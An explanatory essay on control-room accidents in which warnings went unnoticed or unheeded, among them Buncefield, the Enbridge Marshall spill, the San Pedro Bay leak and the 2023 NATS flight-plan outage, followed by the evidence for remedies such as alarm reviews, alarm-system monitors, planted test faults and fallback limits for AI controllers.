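On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. Staff followed the level on a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the filling automatically if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable, so the control room had no warning (Brazier, 2011, *Buncefield why did it happen*, drawing on the official report).

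Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that petrol began to flow into a tank at about seven in the evening, at 550 cubic metres an hour. From about three in the morning the gauge reading stayed the same, although the tank was filling as fast as before. It should have been full by 5:20. Automation World's *UK fire probe could have broad impact* adds that pumping continued, and even sped up, for 40 minutes after the tank began to overflow. The petrol formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded.

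At Buncefield, the level reading on the screen was correct at 3 a.m. and stayed within the normal range for the rest of the night, so it did not look odd. *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016, slides) shows that the level alarm depended on the same gauge as the display, so it could not sound.

A comparison with the flow would have exposed the fault:

expected rise in level = flow × time / area of the tank

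A tank 25 metres across has an area of about 491 square metres. At 550 cubic metres an hour, its level should rise by 550 × (1/6) / 491 = 0.19 metres in ten minutes. A program that compared the expected rise with the recorded rise every ten minutes would have found a discrepancy of 19 centimetres by about 3:10, two hours before the tank was due to be full. By 5:20 nearly 1,300 cubic metres of petrol would have flowed in without any change in the level reading. The check needs a trustworthy flow reading in the same control room and must allow for any petrol leaving the tank at the same time.

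A cruder check, which doesn't require a flow meter, is whether the level reading of a filling tank has changed in the last ten minutes. If it hasn't, something is wrong. The control charts described earlier would not have caught this, because the reading did not move.

The gauge was already known to be unreliable. Elliott counts 14 tank-gauging faults in three months and says that staff did not pass on information about the defects. *The Buncefield Incident* (Howard, 2013) reports that the gauge was working each time the engineer left, so he appeared to have fixed it, but it stuck again after every visit. Nobody seems to have considered replacing the gauge's main working part.

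A repair like this could easily appear to succeed. Fourteen faults in three months is about one every six and a half days. If the faults came at random and the repair had achieved nothing, an engineer who watched the gauge for two hours after a visit still had only about a 1 in 80 chance of seeing it stick. He would have needed about 20 days without a fault to be reasonably confident that it was fixed. The technicians who repeatedly "verified" B1-245 in Washington faced a similar difficulty.

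Like FirstEnergy's alarm program, the high-level switch could fail without any visible sign. It had to act only when a tank was overfull, so until then only a test could reveal that it was broken. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### Which comparison would have exposed each fault

| Accident | What the operators had | Why it looked normal | Revealing comparison |
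|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten | True alarms about one circuit | Thousands of similar alarms every week | Neighbouring circuits, over several days |
| 2003 blackout | No alarms | A healthy grid is quiet too | A regular test signal |
| Buncefield | A constant level | The figure was within the normal range | Flow into the tank |

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Metrorail's operators would have benefited from far fewer alarms, but operators who hear few alarms take longer to notice that the alarm program has failed. Closer attention would probably have helped most at Buncefield, where anyone who knew that the tank was filling could have seen that its displayed level was not rising. At FirstEnergy, an attentive operator would still have needed a reason to check for problems when no alarms were sounding.

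The comparisons also produce false alarms. In August and September 2009, Metrorail's engineers tested 96 track circuits, starting with those their program had flagged, and found the dangerous kind of stray pulse in 20. At some of the other locations, the cause was corrugated rail, which can also make a circuit briefly fail to detect a train. The engineers considered these brief failures harmless, but the NTSB disagreed.

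## Accidents in which alarms or reports were not acted on in time

Nobody with authority acted on Metrorail's work order for five days. In other accidents, people saw the warnings within seconds or minutes, discussed them and telephoned their superiors, but still took hours to act effectively. They spent those hours interpreting the warning, settling who could decide, finding someone able to solve the problem, or carrying out the solution. The time spent on each varied greatly from case to case.

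### Three shifts at Marshall

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an operator in Edmonton, Canada, was shutting down Line 6B, an oil pipeline that crosses Michigan, for a planned stop of ten hours. In the last minute of the shutdown the pipe tore open in a wetland near the town of Marshall. This timeline, in Michigan time, follows the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012):

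| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:58 | The pipe ruptures and three alarms appear almost at once |
| 18:05 | A leak-detection analyst blames a vapour gap in the oil |
| 20:00 to 20:30 | The second shift takes over, and nobody tells the new operator about the alarms |
| 21:25 | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services |
| 04:04 | The second shift restarts the line, and leak alarms begin at 04:12 |
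| 05:03 | The operator stops the line |
| 07:20 | He restarts it with the on-call supervisor's approval |
| 07:52 | He stops it again |
| 10:16 | The third shift asks a regional manager whether to send someone to look, and he sees no need |
| 11:17 | A gas-utility worker reports oil in a creek |
| 11:18 | Staff close the valves on both sides of the rupture |

If an alarm counts as detection, the detection delay was only seconds. The action delay was 17 hours and 20 minutes, of which closing the valves took about a minute. Nearly all the rest was due to a wrong interpretation, which analysts on the first two shifts reached separately and the second shift passed on to the third.

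During the hour and a half in which the pumps ran, they pushed 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81 per cent of the oil spilled. The other 16 hours account for about 160,000 gallons. The staff would have avoided most of the spill if they had left the line off after the planned shutdown, even without working out what was wrong.

The vapour gap, which pipeline staff call column separation, forms when the pressure in a pipe falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour. It looks much like a rupture on the screen, because both cause low pressure and leave some of the oil unaccounted for. Operators close a gap by pumping in more oil until the pipe is full, but if the pipe has ruptured, this spills more oil. The leak alarm on the first evening also cleared within minutes, which reassured the operators, but such alarms always cleared after a shutdown because the oil had stopped flowing.

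During the first restart, the gap became a much less plausible explanation. The pressure just beyond Marshall never rose above 3 pounds per square inch. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after almost an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. Company procedure called for the confirmed-leak response when the shortfall exceeded 10 per cent, and this one was roughly 80 per cent. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the stop or it was leaking. The colleague later told investigators that he had suggested a leak to both shift supervisors and the analyst, who dismissed the idea.

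### Who had the authority to decide

Operators at Enbridge, which ran the line, could stop a pipeline on their own authority, but in practice they deferred to the analyst who judged alarms from the leak-detection software. His instructions were to report that the software was unreliable when there was a vapour gap, and to leave the decision about the pipeline to the operator. But when a shift supervisor asked whether the alarm was valid, he replied that it was "false", which in the control room meant that the line could run again.

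The analyst meant, or should have meant, that the alarm provided no reliable information about whether the pipe was leaking, but his colleagues understood him to mean that there was no leak. After the accident he told investigators that it was the operator's job to work that out from the pressures. Each side could therefore believe that the other had decided whether there was a leak.

The on-call supervisor could then treat the alarms as a sign of a leak, or treat them as a sign of a gap and try again. He suggested trying again. It would have been easier to settle the question by sending someone to look at the pipe, since the company had a maintenance shop in Marshall. When the third shift finally proposed this, the regional manager argued that if there were a rupture, "someone's going to notice that, you know and smell it".

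Residents had been smelling the oil since the previous evening and had called the emergency number. Firefighters searched for natural gas with an instrument that would probably have detected the oil only at very close range, and found nothing. When seven more people called over the next 14 hours, the dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated. Nobody called the pipeline company, and its staff took the lack of calls as evidence that the pipe was intact.

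### How the ten-minute rule gave way

Enbridge already required operators to shut down and isolate any line with abnormal pressures or flows that they could not explain within ten minutes. It introduced the rule after another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in March 1991 and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control room had blamed a vapour gap and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour.

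Under this wording, an operator who believed there was a vapour gap had an explanation, and could think that the rule no longer applied. Yet the rule existed because operators had wrongly believed in such a gap. A separate procedure for suspected gaps partly solved this problem by requiring a shutdown if the gap had not closed within ten minutes. On the morning of 26 July, that limit expired soon after the first restart.

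At that point, an operator at the next desk told a shift supervisor about a draft procedure that the company had circulated for comment in May. It let staff starting a line with a known gap estimate how long the pipe would take to fill, and the ten-minute limit began only after that time had passed. The supervisor estimated 20 minutes. Even if he started counting at 04:24, when the line had already been running for 20 minutes, the new limit ended at 04:54, but the pumps ran until 05:03. The second restart lasted 32 minutes.

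The draft was probably not the main reason for the breach of the ten-minute limit. One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding it, since most such alarms turned out to be gaps and more pumping usually closed them. This is another case of the normalisation of deviance, and the rule may have made it more dangerous, because managers were confident that the pumps would stop after ten minutes and no leak could become very large. At 396,000 gallons an hour, ten minutes of pumping delivers 66,000 gallons, about a tenth of what the two restarts delivered.

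### Eight alarms in San Pedro Bay

The pipeline in San Pedro Bay, California, carries oil 17 miles from a group of offshore platforms to Long Beach. On 1 October 2021 it began to leak, and its operators received their first leak alarm at 16:10. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) records what they did after each alarm:

| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted | Minutes from restart to next alarm |
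|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | 17:10 | 17:40 | 12 |
| 17:52 | 17:53 | 19:03 | 12 |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | 20:29 | 10 |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | 21:12 | 11 |
| 21:23 | 21:24 | 21:44 | 17 |
| 22:01 | 22:33 | 23:15 | 15 |
| 23:30 | about 02:20 | 05:11 | 17 |
| 05:28 | 06:04 | No restart | |

The operators spent almost all of the 14 hours looking for a reason why the alarms might be false. Lack of authority was not the problem, because they could stop the pump whenever they wanted and did so eight times. Stopping it did not take long either.

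The operators had some reason to doubt the leak alarms. Earlier that day, a fault on the platform had sent up to 100 times the normal amount of water into the pipeline, and they thought this had upset the leak-detection system. They had also received repeated alarms about lost communication between the platform and the shore, including six in two hours. The day operator said afterwards that he took the first leak alarm for another of these, because "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB checked the records and found no correlation between the two kinds of alarm.

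The system also wrongly placed the leak at mile 0, on the platform, when the oil was escaping several miles away under the sea. A colleague inspected the platform's pumps, meters and pipework and found no oil, which seemed to confirm that the alarm was false. But the system calculated the location from only two pressure meters, one at each end of the line, and the company's spill plan warned that the error was larger for smaller leaks. The absence of oil on the platform was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm.

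As the evening went on, the alarms became stronger evidence of a leak. Each restart was in effect a test, and an alarm followed within 17 minutes every time. A supervisor restarted the leak-detection system before the fourth alarm, and the night operator switched to a different flow meter before the fifth. The alarms still returned, which made a software glitch or a faulty meter less likely. The excess water remained a possible explanation, but it became less likely as the hours passed.

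Around midnight, the crew began comparing meter readings at the two ends of the pipeline by hand. They found 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. They stopped the pump and sent a boat to look for oil, but it was dark and the boat's crew had only a spotlight, flashlights and their sense of smell. The boat's crew reported finding no oil, and a minute later the operator restarted the pump.

Such a search should not have changed his mind much. Suppose he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a leak, and a boat at night would miss a slick 70 per cent of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a leak only to 41 per cent. The same boat found the oil soon after eight the next morning.

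As at Marshall, outsiders had noticed the spill long before. A ship's crew reported a slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30, and a satellite image from 18:58 also showed what might be oil. Either observation would have helped the control room, because it did not depend on the pipeline's own instruments. But nobody told the pipeline company, because the source of the oil was unknown.

### The part played by training

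The company's written procedure instructed operators, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the system indicated one, and to isolate it by closing valves at three locations. The operators stopped the pump repeatedly but did not isolate the line. Five minutes after the first alarm, about 34 barrels had escaped, according to a later inspection. The total spill was an estimated 588 barrels.

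The NTSB attributes the response mainly to poor training. The operators had no formal training that would have helped them fully understand the leak-detection system, and the company could not show that it had practised an emergency shutdown of the line in the previous five years. This explains well why they trusted the reported location and treated each alarm as a technical fault, but less well why they ignored the red instruction, which they could have followed without understanding the software.

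Tiredness may have contributed. The day operator had slept for about two hours after an 18-hour shift. The NTSB gives little weight to this, partly because the night operator agreed with the day operator's assessment. But colleagues had woken the night operator by about 14:00 to help with the water problem, so by the eighth alarm he had probably been awake for more than 15 hours.

The time of the first warning is also debatable. On 25 January, more than eight months before the leak, two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipeline in a storm. Alarms alerted the harbour's traffic service that the ships were moving, but its staff had no display of the pipeline and were busy with many other ships. Neither they nor the crews told the pipeline company. The damaged pipe then slowly cracked under normal use. An underwater survey in February could have revealed that an anchor had moved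 the pipe, and the company could have repaired it before any oil escaped.

### Six hours to restore Britain's flight plans

On 28 August 2023, a computer system that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers stopped working. Unlike the pipeline operators, the engineers knew immediately that something had failed. The times below come from the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator.

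The cause was the flight plan for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris. It included a waypoint called DVL, the code for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. While looking for where the aircraft would leave British airspace, the software mistook the American waypoint for the French one, so the flight seemed to leave Britain before it had arrived. The software shut itself down to avoid sending false data to air traffic controllers. A backup took over, but it ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so at busy times.

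| Time | Since failure | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems stop, and the engineer on site begins checks |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | First contact with the on-call engineer, who is at home |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | They agree that the on-call engineer should come in |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The on-call engineer arrives |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | They contact a design expert |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The design expert holds a call with the software's supplier |
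| 12:58 | 4:26 | The supplier tells them how to isolate the faulty plan |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |

About 70 per cent of the delay was spent on escalation, before the call with the supplier. Finding the solution then took 19 minutes, or 5 per cent, and carrying it out and testing it took the remaining 25 per cent.

A full restart was impossible from home, so the on-call engineer had to travel to work, which took an hour and a half. But restarting could not solve the problem because the faulty plan was still first in the queue of a separate message system. Whenever the engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan came back and caused another shutdown. The engineers knew each system mainly by itself, while the supplier knew how the two interacted.

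If the engineers had called the supplier at 09:06 and everything afterwards had taken as long as it did, automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, six minutes before restrictions on flights began. The supplier told the panel that the engineers' earlier work had allowed it to rule out several causes quickly, so the repair would probably have taken longer after a call at 09:06. Still, even a delay of an hour or two would have spared many of the more than 700,000 people affected.

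NATS, the company that runs the system, found in its own investigation that its staff had followed the escalation procedures, which required engineers to try each level of expertise before moving to the next. It also found that contacting the supplier earlier would most likely have led to a faster solution. Trying each level in turn is sensible for everyday faults because it avoids bothering an expert about a problem that a restart would solve, but it means that the people most likely to understand an unfamiliar fault hear about it last. The CAA review adds that decisions were made jointly, so no one was in charge of the whole incident and able to cut the process short.

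### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. In the half-hour before, power had begun to oscillate between distant parts of the European grid. Operators noticed the oscillations and damped them by reducing Spain's exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain.

These steps also raised the voltage, because high-voltage lines that carry little power tend to push it up. Generators then began to disconnect, as they do to prevent damage when the voltage is too high. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The final collapse took about 90 seconds.

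An operator could do very little in that time, and only automatic equipment could have responded fast enough. In the formaldehyde simulator, even students with AI advice took longer than that, on average, to first act on a failed pressure control. Experienced grid operators might be faster, but they would have had to recognise a cascade across a whole country, choose a remedy and get distant power stations to carry it out.

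People could have influenced the outcome earlier, either in that half-hour or when they planned which power stations would be running. A faster response to the oscillations might not have helped, because the operators already responded quickly and their response raised the voltage. They were not necessarily wrong to respond this way, since undamped oscillations can also break up a grid. A short action delay therefore does not guarantee a good outcome, because the response to one problem can make another worse.

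The European investigation published its final report in March 2026, about eleven months after a collapse that lasted a minute and a half.

### Were the operators negligent?

One test of negligence is whether other competent people would have acted the same way with the same information. By that test, individual carelessness is a poor explanation for the mistakes at Marshall and in San Pedro Bay. At Marshall, two analysts on different shifts blamed a vapour gap, and several supervisors and a manager accepted this. In San Pedro Bay, the day and night operators agreed that the first alarm was false.

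But these people did not judge independently, because most of those at Marshall had heard about the gap from an analyst or from someone who had talked to one. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence. It was possible to do better at the time, since others with much the same information suspected a leak, including the terminal operator and the operator who restarted the line. On the third shift, an operator looked up the pressure record, saw the large drop from the previous evening and immediately told his supervisor.

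In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year with two shifts a day. One analyst estimated that three in five were due to vapour gaps. Few of the staff had ever experienced a rupture. A vapour gap was therefore a reasonable first guess on the first evening, during a shutdown. Checking the line's history would have given them reason to doubt this, because Line 6B had had only three such alarms in the past year, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat.

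By five in the morning, the guess was no longer reasonable. Most of the oil had failed to arrive, the pressure had not risen and the company's limit had passed. The analyst had one more reason to distrust the software, because nobody had entered some valve closures into it, but the evidence of low pressure and missing oil did not depend on the software. A spill costs so much that even a modest probability of a rupture would have made it cheaper to wait with the pumps off. The second restart is very hard to defend, though several people share the blame with the company, which had let staff treat its limit as optional.

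The British engineers have the best defence, because the supplier said they could not reasonably have been expected to find the cause without its help. The supplier is not neutral, since it had left out the code NATS had asked for to handle duplicate waypoints, but nothing in the timeline contradicts its statement. The engineers also followed their procedures, while the pipeline staff broke theirs. Both groups acted late, so whether people followed the rules is a poor guide to whether they could have acted sooner.

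### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias is hard to avoid when reading an accident report. Readers of the Marshall timeline know from its first line that the pipe broke at 17:58, so each later alarm looks like an obvious sign of a rupture. The operator saw the same alarms without knowing that the pipe had broken.

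A timeline also leaves out whatever turned out not to matter. The table above omits the three other pipelines that the first operator at Marshall was responsible for that evening, as well as similar-looking alarms on other days that did not indicate a problem. An investigator has to leave most of this out to produce a readable account, but doing so makes the important signals stand out far more than they did in the control room.

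The best protection against hindsight is evidence of what people thought before they knew the outcome. In the Marshall accident, the control room recorded its telephone calls, and in one of them the operator says that the situation looks like a leak, which we can't dismiss as hindsight. What people tell investigators weeks later is weaker evidence, because they have learned the outcome and may have reason to protect themselves. One example is the analyst's claim that the decision was the operator's to make, although the written instructions support it.

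### Why accident reports cannot give rates

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that operators usually take hours to respond to a serious alarm, or that interpretation usually takes longest. Accident reports cannot support either claim, because investigators choose cases by their outcome. For Enbridge's ten-minute rule, there are four possibilities:

| | Pipe ruptured | Pipe intact |
|---|---|---|
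| Staff exceeded the limit | Large spill and a long public report | Nothing happens, and no public report |
| Staff stopped in time | Smaller spill, perhaps a short report | Some lost pumping time, and no public report |

To find out how dangerous it was to exceed the limit, we would need to know how often staff did so while the pipe was intact. If they had exceeded it 500 times in ten years, with one rupture, the risk would be 1 in 500. With only 20 cases it would be 1 in 20, yet the report on Marshall would read almost the same.

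The harmless cases become known only by chance. For example, an operator told the NTSB that staff had used the draft procedure once before, to start a line they had deliberately drained. Outsiders would probably never have heard of that earlier use if the pipe at Marshall had not ruptured. Prompt responses are also underrepresented, because an operator who stops the pumps after three minutes may prevent an accident that would have been investigated.

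Event logs could supply the missing figures. A company could search several years of records for every leak alarm, measure how long the pumps kept running and check whether there was a leak. That would give a rate, at least for that company and for leaks that somebody found. The logs would not show what the operators were thinking, which accident reports cover much better.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Marshall spill showed that Enbridge's ten-minute rule might not keep a spill small, although managers had believed it always would. The British failure likewise showed that a backup does not protect against every fault in the main system.

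Even a thorough report can get part of the cause wrong. In June 2024, the month after the British panel completed its report, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have set the faulty plan aside for manual processing and carried on. The supplier had rewritten the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check that did this. NATS had not known that the check existed.

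This discovery, which the CAA review describes in an addendum, weakens an argument in the original report. NATS had pointed out that the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting such a case, which suggested that the failure was almost impossible to foresee. But that total goes back to 2018, and the plans processed before the rewrite don't show how the new version would cope, because the plan that caused the failure would not have stopped the old one.

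## Remedies, the rules that require them, and the evidence that they work

Accident investigators usually make recommendations, and regulators turn some of them into rules. Hardly any of these rules followed a trial comparing control rooms that used the remedy with similar ones that did not, because serious accidents are too rare. If a control room had a serious accident every 50 years on average and a remedy halved the risk, researchers with 100 control rooms in each group would need more than 20 years to be reasonably sure of the difference. Most tests therefore measure something more frequent, such as how many planted faults people find, and don't show how much the remedy reduces accidents.

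### Fewer and better alarms

In an alarm review, which engineers call rationalisation, staff record the cause of every alarm, what the operator should do, how much time there is, and what happens if nobody acts. At the town's pumping station, a late refill sets off the low-water alarm most nights and requires no action from the operator, so staff should remove that alarm. They could replace it with one that sounds only if the refill has not started by half past three.

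Engineers can also stop alarms from repeating. If the outlet pressure hovers around its 4.5 bar limit, small fluctuations may set off the alarm dozens of times an hour. With a deadband of 0.1 bar, the alarm clears only when the pressure rises above 4.6 bar. A ten-second delay makes the system ignore shorter dips, but it also delays the alarm for a real drop by ten seconds.

A review makes each remaining alarm more likely to be true. The unreliable monitor in the earlier example raised 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million hours. If engineers removed 90 per cent of the false alarms and accidentally removed two true ones, 97 of the remaining 1,100 or so alarms would be true, or about 9 per cent instead of 1. That is still low, but people respond to such changes. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that about nine in ten participants in a laboratory experiment answered alarms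 roughly as often as the alarms were true.

One of the clearest before-and-after results comes from a Boston hospital ward where staff reset the heart monitors to sound only when somebody had to respond (Whalen and colleagues, 2014). Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000. Staff found no harm from missed alarms, and emergency resuscitation calls fell by half. The fall in calls may be partly chance, because the pilot covered one ward for a few weeks, with few resuscitations and no comparison ward.

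Industrial companies more often report only the number of alarms, which they can easily reduce by deleting some. The cut in leak alarms after the Gramercy accident, for example, gave operators less to read, but it is not evidence that they found leaks sooner.

Errington, Reising and colleagues (2005) used a simulator to directly measure the performance of two groups of working operators at a Canadian chemical company. One group used conventional screens, while the other used redesigned screens with less clutter and with alarms and trends built into the overview.

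| Measure | Conventional screens | Redesigned screens |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Dealt with it successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time taken | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

The first row is the most relevant to drift because it concerns problems that have not yet triggered an alarm. But the groups were small, the faults developed within minutes, and the researchers worked with an industry consortium that promotes this design.

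ISA-18.2, an American industry standard from 2009, and IEC 62682, its international counterpart, cover the whole process of managing alarms, from a written policy to reviews, target alarm rates and audits. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. The American pipeline control-room rule, also from 2009, is law. It requires the handover procedures and the monthly search for off-scan sensors mentioned earlier. Companies must also check each month for alarms that someone has switched off, false alarms, and manually entered readings left in place too long. At least once a year, they must check alarm limits and descriptions, and whether operators have enough time to respond.

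The pipeline rule was based on accident investigations and the NTSB's study of control rooms, not on a trial of alarm reduction. It had been in force for about a decade when operators in San Pedro Bay restarted their pump after seven leak alarms. One accident doesn't show that the rule fails on average, but a well-managed alarm list evidently doesn't guarantee that operators will believe an alarm.

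### A monitor on the alarm system

FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working at about 14:14 on the day of the 2003 blackout. The first of the three lines that touched trees went out of service at 15:05. A test signal every minute would therefore have alerted the operators to the alarm failure about 50 minutes before the first line went out. During that time, an automatic message notified the company's computer staff that a server had failed, but they did not tell the operators.

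The North American grid standard TOP-010 now covers both problems. The requirement took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout. Companies that operate transmission networks or balance supply and demand must have a monitor that notifies their operators, not just their computer staff, when the alarm program fails. Under the accompanying guidance, the monitor must not fail at the same time as the program it watches.

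A monitor that checks only whether the alarm program is running might have missed the failure in Ohio, because the program had stalled while processing an event but had not shut down. A safer method tests the whole path, using a separate device that sends the program an artificial reading beyond the alarm limit and waits for the matching alarm at the other end. The system hides this test alarm from the operators and alerts them only if it fails to arrive.

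Some test signals will get lost for harmless reasons. If one in 1,000 is lost this way, a device that sends one a minute and raises an alarm at every loss will average 1.4 false alarms a day. If it waits for two losses in a row, and losses are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every two years and take only a minute longer to report a real failure.

No field trial supports TOP-010, but it needs one less than the other rules do, because a company can stop the alarm program on a spare system and see whether the operators receive a notification. The remedy covers a narrow fault. If a worn pump sped up, no reading would cross a limit, and the monitor would still report a healthy alarm system. TOP-010 also requires a procedure for judging the quality of incoming data, which is closer to the problem of a drifting sensor, but each company sets its own criteria for good data.

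### Planted test faults

At many airports, X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to a real bag and reveal afterwards that it was a test. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback. Wolfe and colleagues' experiment with professional screeners supports the idea. However, it tested them on only one set of bags after a burst of frequent threats, so it does not show whether people stay alert through years of occasional tests.

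To test operators, a program could add an error to the reading on their screen while the automated controller and the safety systems keep using the real one. If each desk had two such tests a month and one real fault every 10,000 hours on average, its operators would face about 27 tests for every real fault. The tests would also measure how often operators detect faults, which control rooms mostly don't know. If operators found 18 of 24 planted faults in a year, their detection rate would be 75 per cent, with a plausible range from 53 to 90.

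An operator could mistake a real fault for a test. Companies would have to require operators to respond normally until the program reveals the test, and would have to end the test before the operator changed anything on the real plant. Planted alarms also add to the alarm load.

A live test of slow drift would take months. A company could instead add artificial signs of wear to a copy of last year's log and give it to the engineer who does the monthly review, much as Cerqueira and colleagues inserted changes into data to test drift detectors. The engineer would know that such tests happen, but not in which months.

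The American pipeline rule requires training in recognising abnormal conditions, but it does not require planted faults. The training uses a simulator or a discussion exercise, so everyone knows that a fault is coming.

### Scheduled manual operation

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in a flight simulation, where participants watched an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel. For the first 40 minutes they caught few of the automation's failures. Some groups then took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed it. Afterwards, these groups caught significantly more failures than groups whose engine task stayed automated.

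The experiment was too short to show how long the benefit lasts. It also concerns attention, whereas Bainbridge worried at least as much about skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested skill in 16 airline pilots by switching off automation in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who had stayed mentally involved while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better.

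If the same holds in a chemical plant, letting an operator turn a valve for an hour will preserve the wrong skill. Practice sessions should include working out from the readings what the plant is doing. Suppose five crews at Yokkaichi work 12-hour shifts and each runs the column by hand for one shift a month. Each crew would make about 48 adjustments, and the plant would give up a twelfth of the learned controller's savings. This seems affordable, though nobody has measured whether it is enough practice to preserve the skill.

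People can lose skill quickly. A study at four Polish clinics measured how often doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced an AI aid to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Gaube and colleagues cite the study as evidence of lost expertise. It did not test a remedy, and because it was observational, a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

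Rules on practice vary by industry. American nuclear operators must pass an operating test every year. Pipeline companies must test once a year whether their communications would allow staff to run the line manually, but this tests the plan more than anyone's skill.

Recent proposals go further. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) suggests a reserve of trained people who drill and recertify periodically, in sectors including grid operations. It cites as a warning the start of the pandemic, when unemployment claims surged and American states had to call back retired programmers who knew COBOL, an old programming language, to keep the benefit systems running. An opinion piece, Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), proposes that control rooms sometimes run with part of their AI unavailable, so that operators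 learn which decisions become slower and which operations they must suspend. Both ideas plausibly extend the experiments with pilots, but neither has been trialled.

### Limits and fallback for learned controllers

An operator who switches off a learned controller needs another way to run the plant. The Mail & Guardian article notes that a company may have the power to override an AI system but lack the ability to operate without it.

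In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies to:

- provide a way back to traditional automation or manual operation for every process that uses AI,
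- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant returns to a system without AI,
- limit active control by AI without a person in the loop,
- set safe operating bounds and use them to detect drift,
- log the AI system's decisions under an identity of its own,
- train staff to check its output against other sensors, or their own senses.

Suppose a learned controller chooses the pressure set point at the pumping station. A separate program with written rules accepts only values between 4.8 and 5.4 bar. If the controller outputs a value outside that range, or the pressure itself falls too far, the program switches to a fixed set point of 5.0 bar and the ordinary pump-speed formula.

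The switch has to happen before the pressure reaches the lowest safe value, because the fallback needs time to work:

switching limit = lowest safe pressure + fastest fall × time the fallback needs

If the lowest safe pressure is 4.5 bar, the pressure can drop by 0.02 bar a second, and the fallback needs ten seconds to stop the drop, the program has to switch to the fallback at 4.7 bar.

The handover can also cause a disturbance. The pump-speed formula contains a running sum of past errors, which may be badly out of date if the formula has been idle for months. If the pump is running at 88 per cent and the stored sum corresponds to 70 per cent, the speed will immediately drop 18 points. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the idle formula's sum to match the pump's actual speed.

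Limits protect a plant against harmful commands much better than against drift. A learned controller can raise the set point from 5.0 to 5.3 bar over a year without leaving the permitted range, but this wastes energy and strains old pipes. To notice the change, the utility could run the ordinary rules alongside the learned controller, without connecting them to the pump, and chart the difference between the two set points. The fallback also fails if it depends on the same faulty pressure sensor as the learned controller.

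The agencies are right to be cautious about active control, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. But approving each change separately is a poor way to catch drift. CISA partly allows for this by calling for human intervention at safety thresholds or when the system disagrees with other sensors. It also advises companies to compare how often an AI system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in infrastructure plants.

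The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies give no trial results for their advice on limits and fallback. The best evidence is the successful trials described earlier, in which learned controllers ran inside such limits. In the large data centre, the system broke no limit in 2,000 hours, but the true rate could be as high as one breach in about 670 hours, or roughly one a month. A utility could learn more by disconnecting its learned controller at a random time each week and recording whether the pressure stays in range. After 60 successes in a row, the chance that a handover fails would probably be below 5 per cent.

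International standards bodies have begun to publish similar ideas. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents from 2024: an ISO/IEC report on adding non-AI safety functions to AI-controlled equipment, and a specification on verifying that people can observe a system and take control of it in time.

In a December 2026 Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues warn that safeguards for AI will become difficult and prohibitively expensive to add if companies wait until they depend on it. They base this on experience with earlier technology, such as that of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the consequences ever since. Fallback seems a good example, because a utility that keeps its old automated controller when it installs a learned one pays little, while one that has scrapped it must design and test a replacement.

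### Thirty minutes to close a valve

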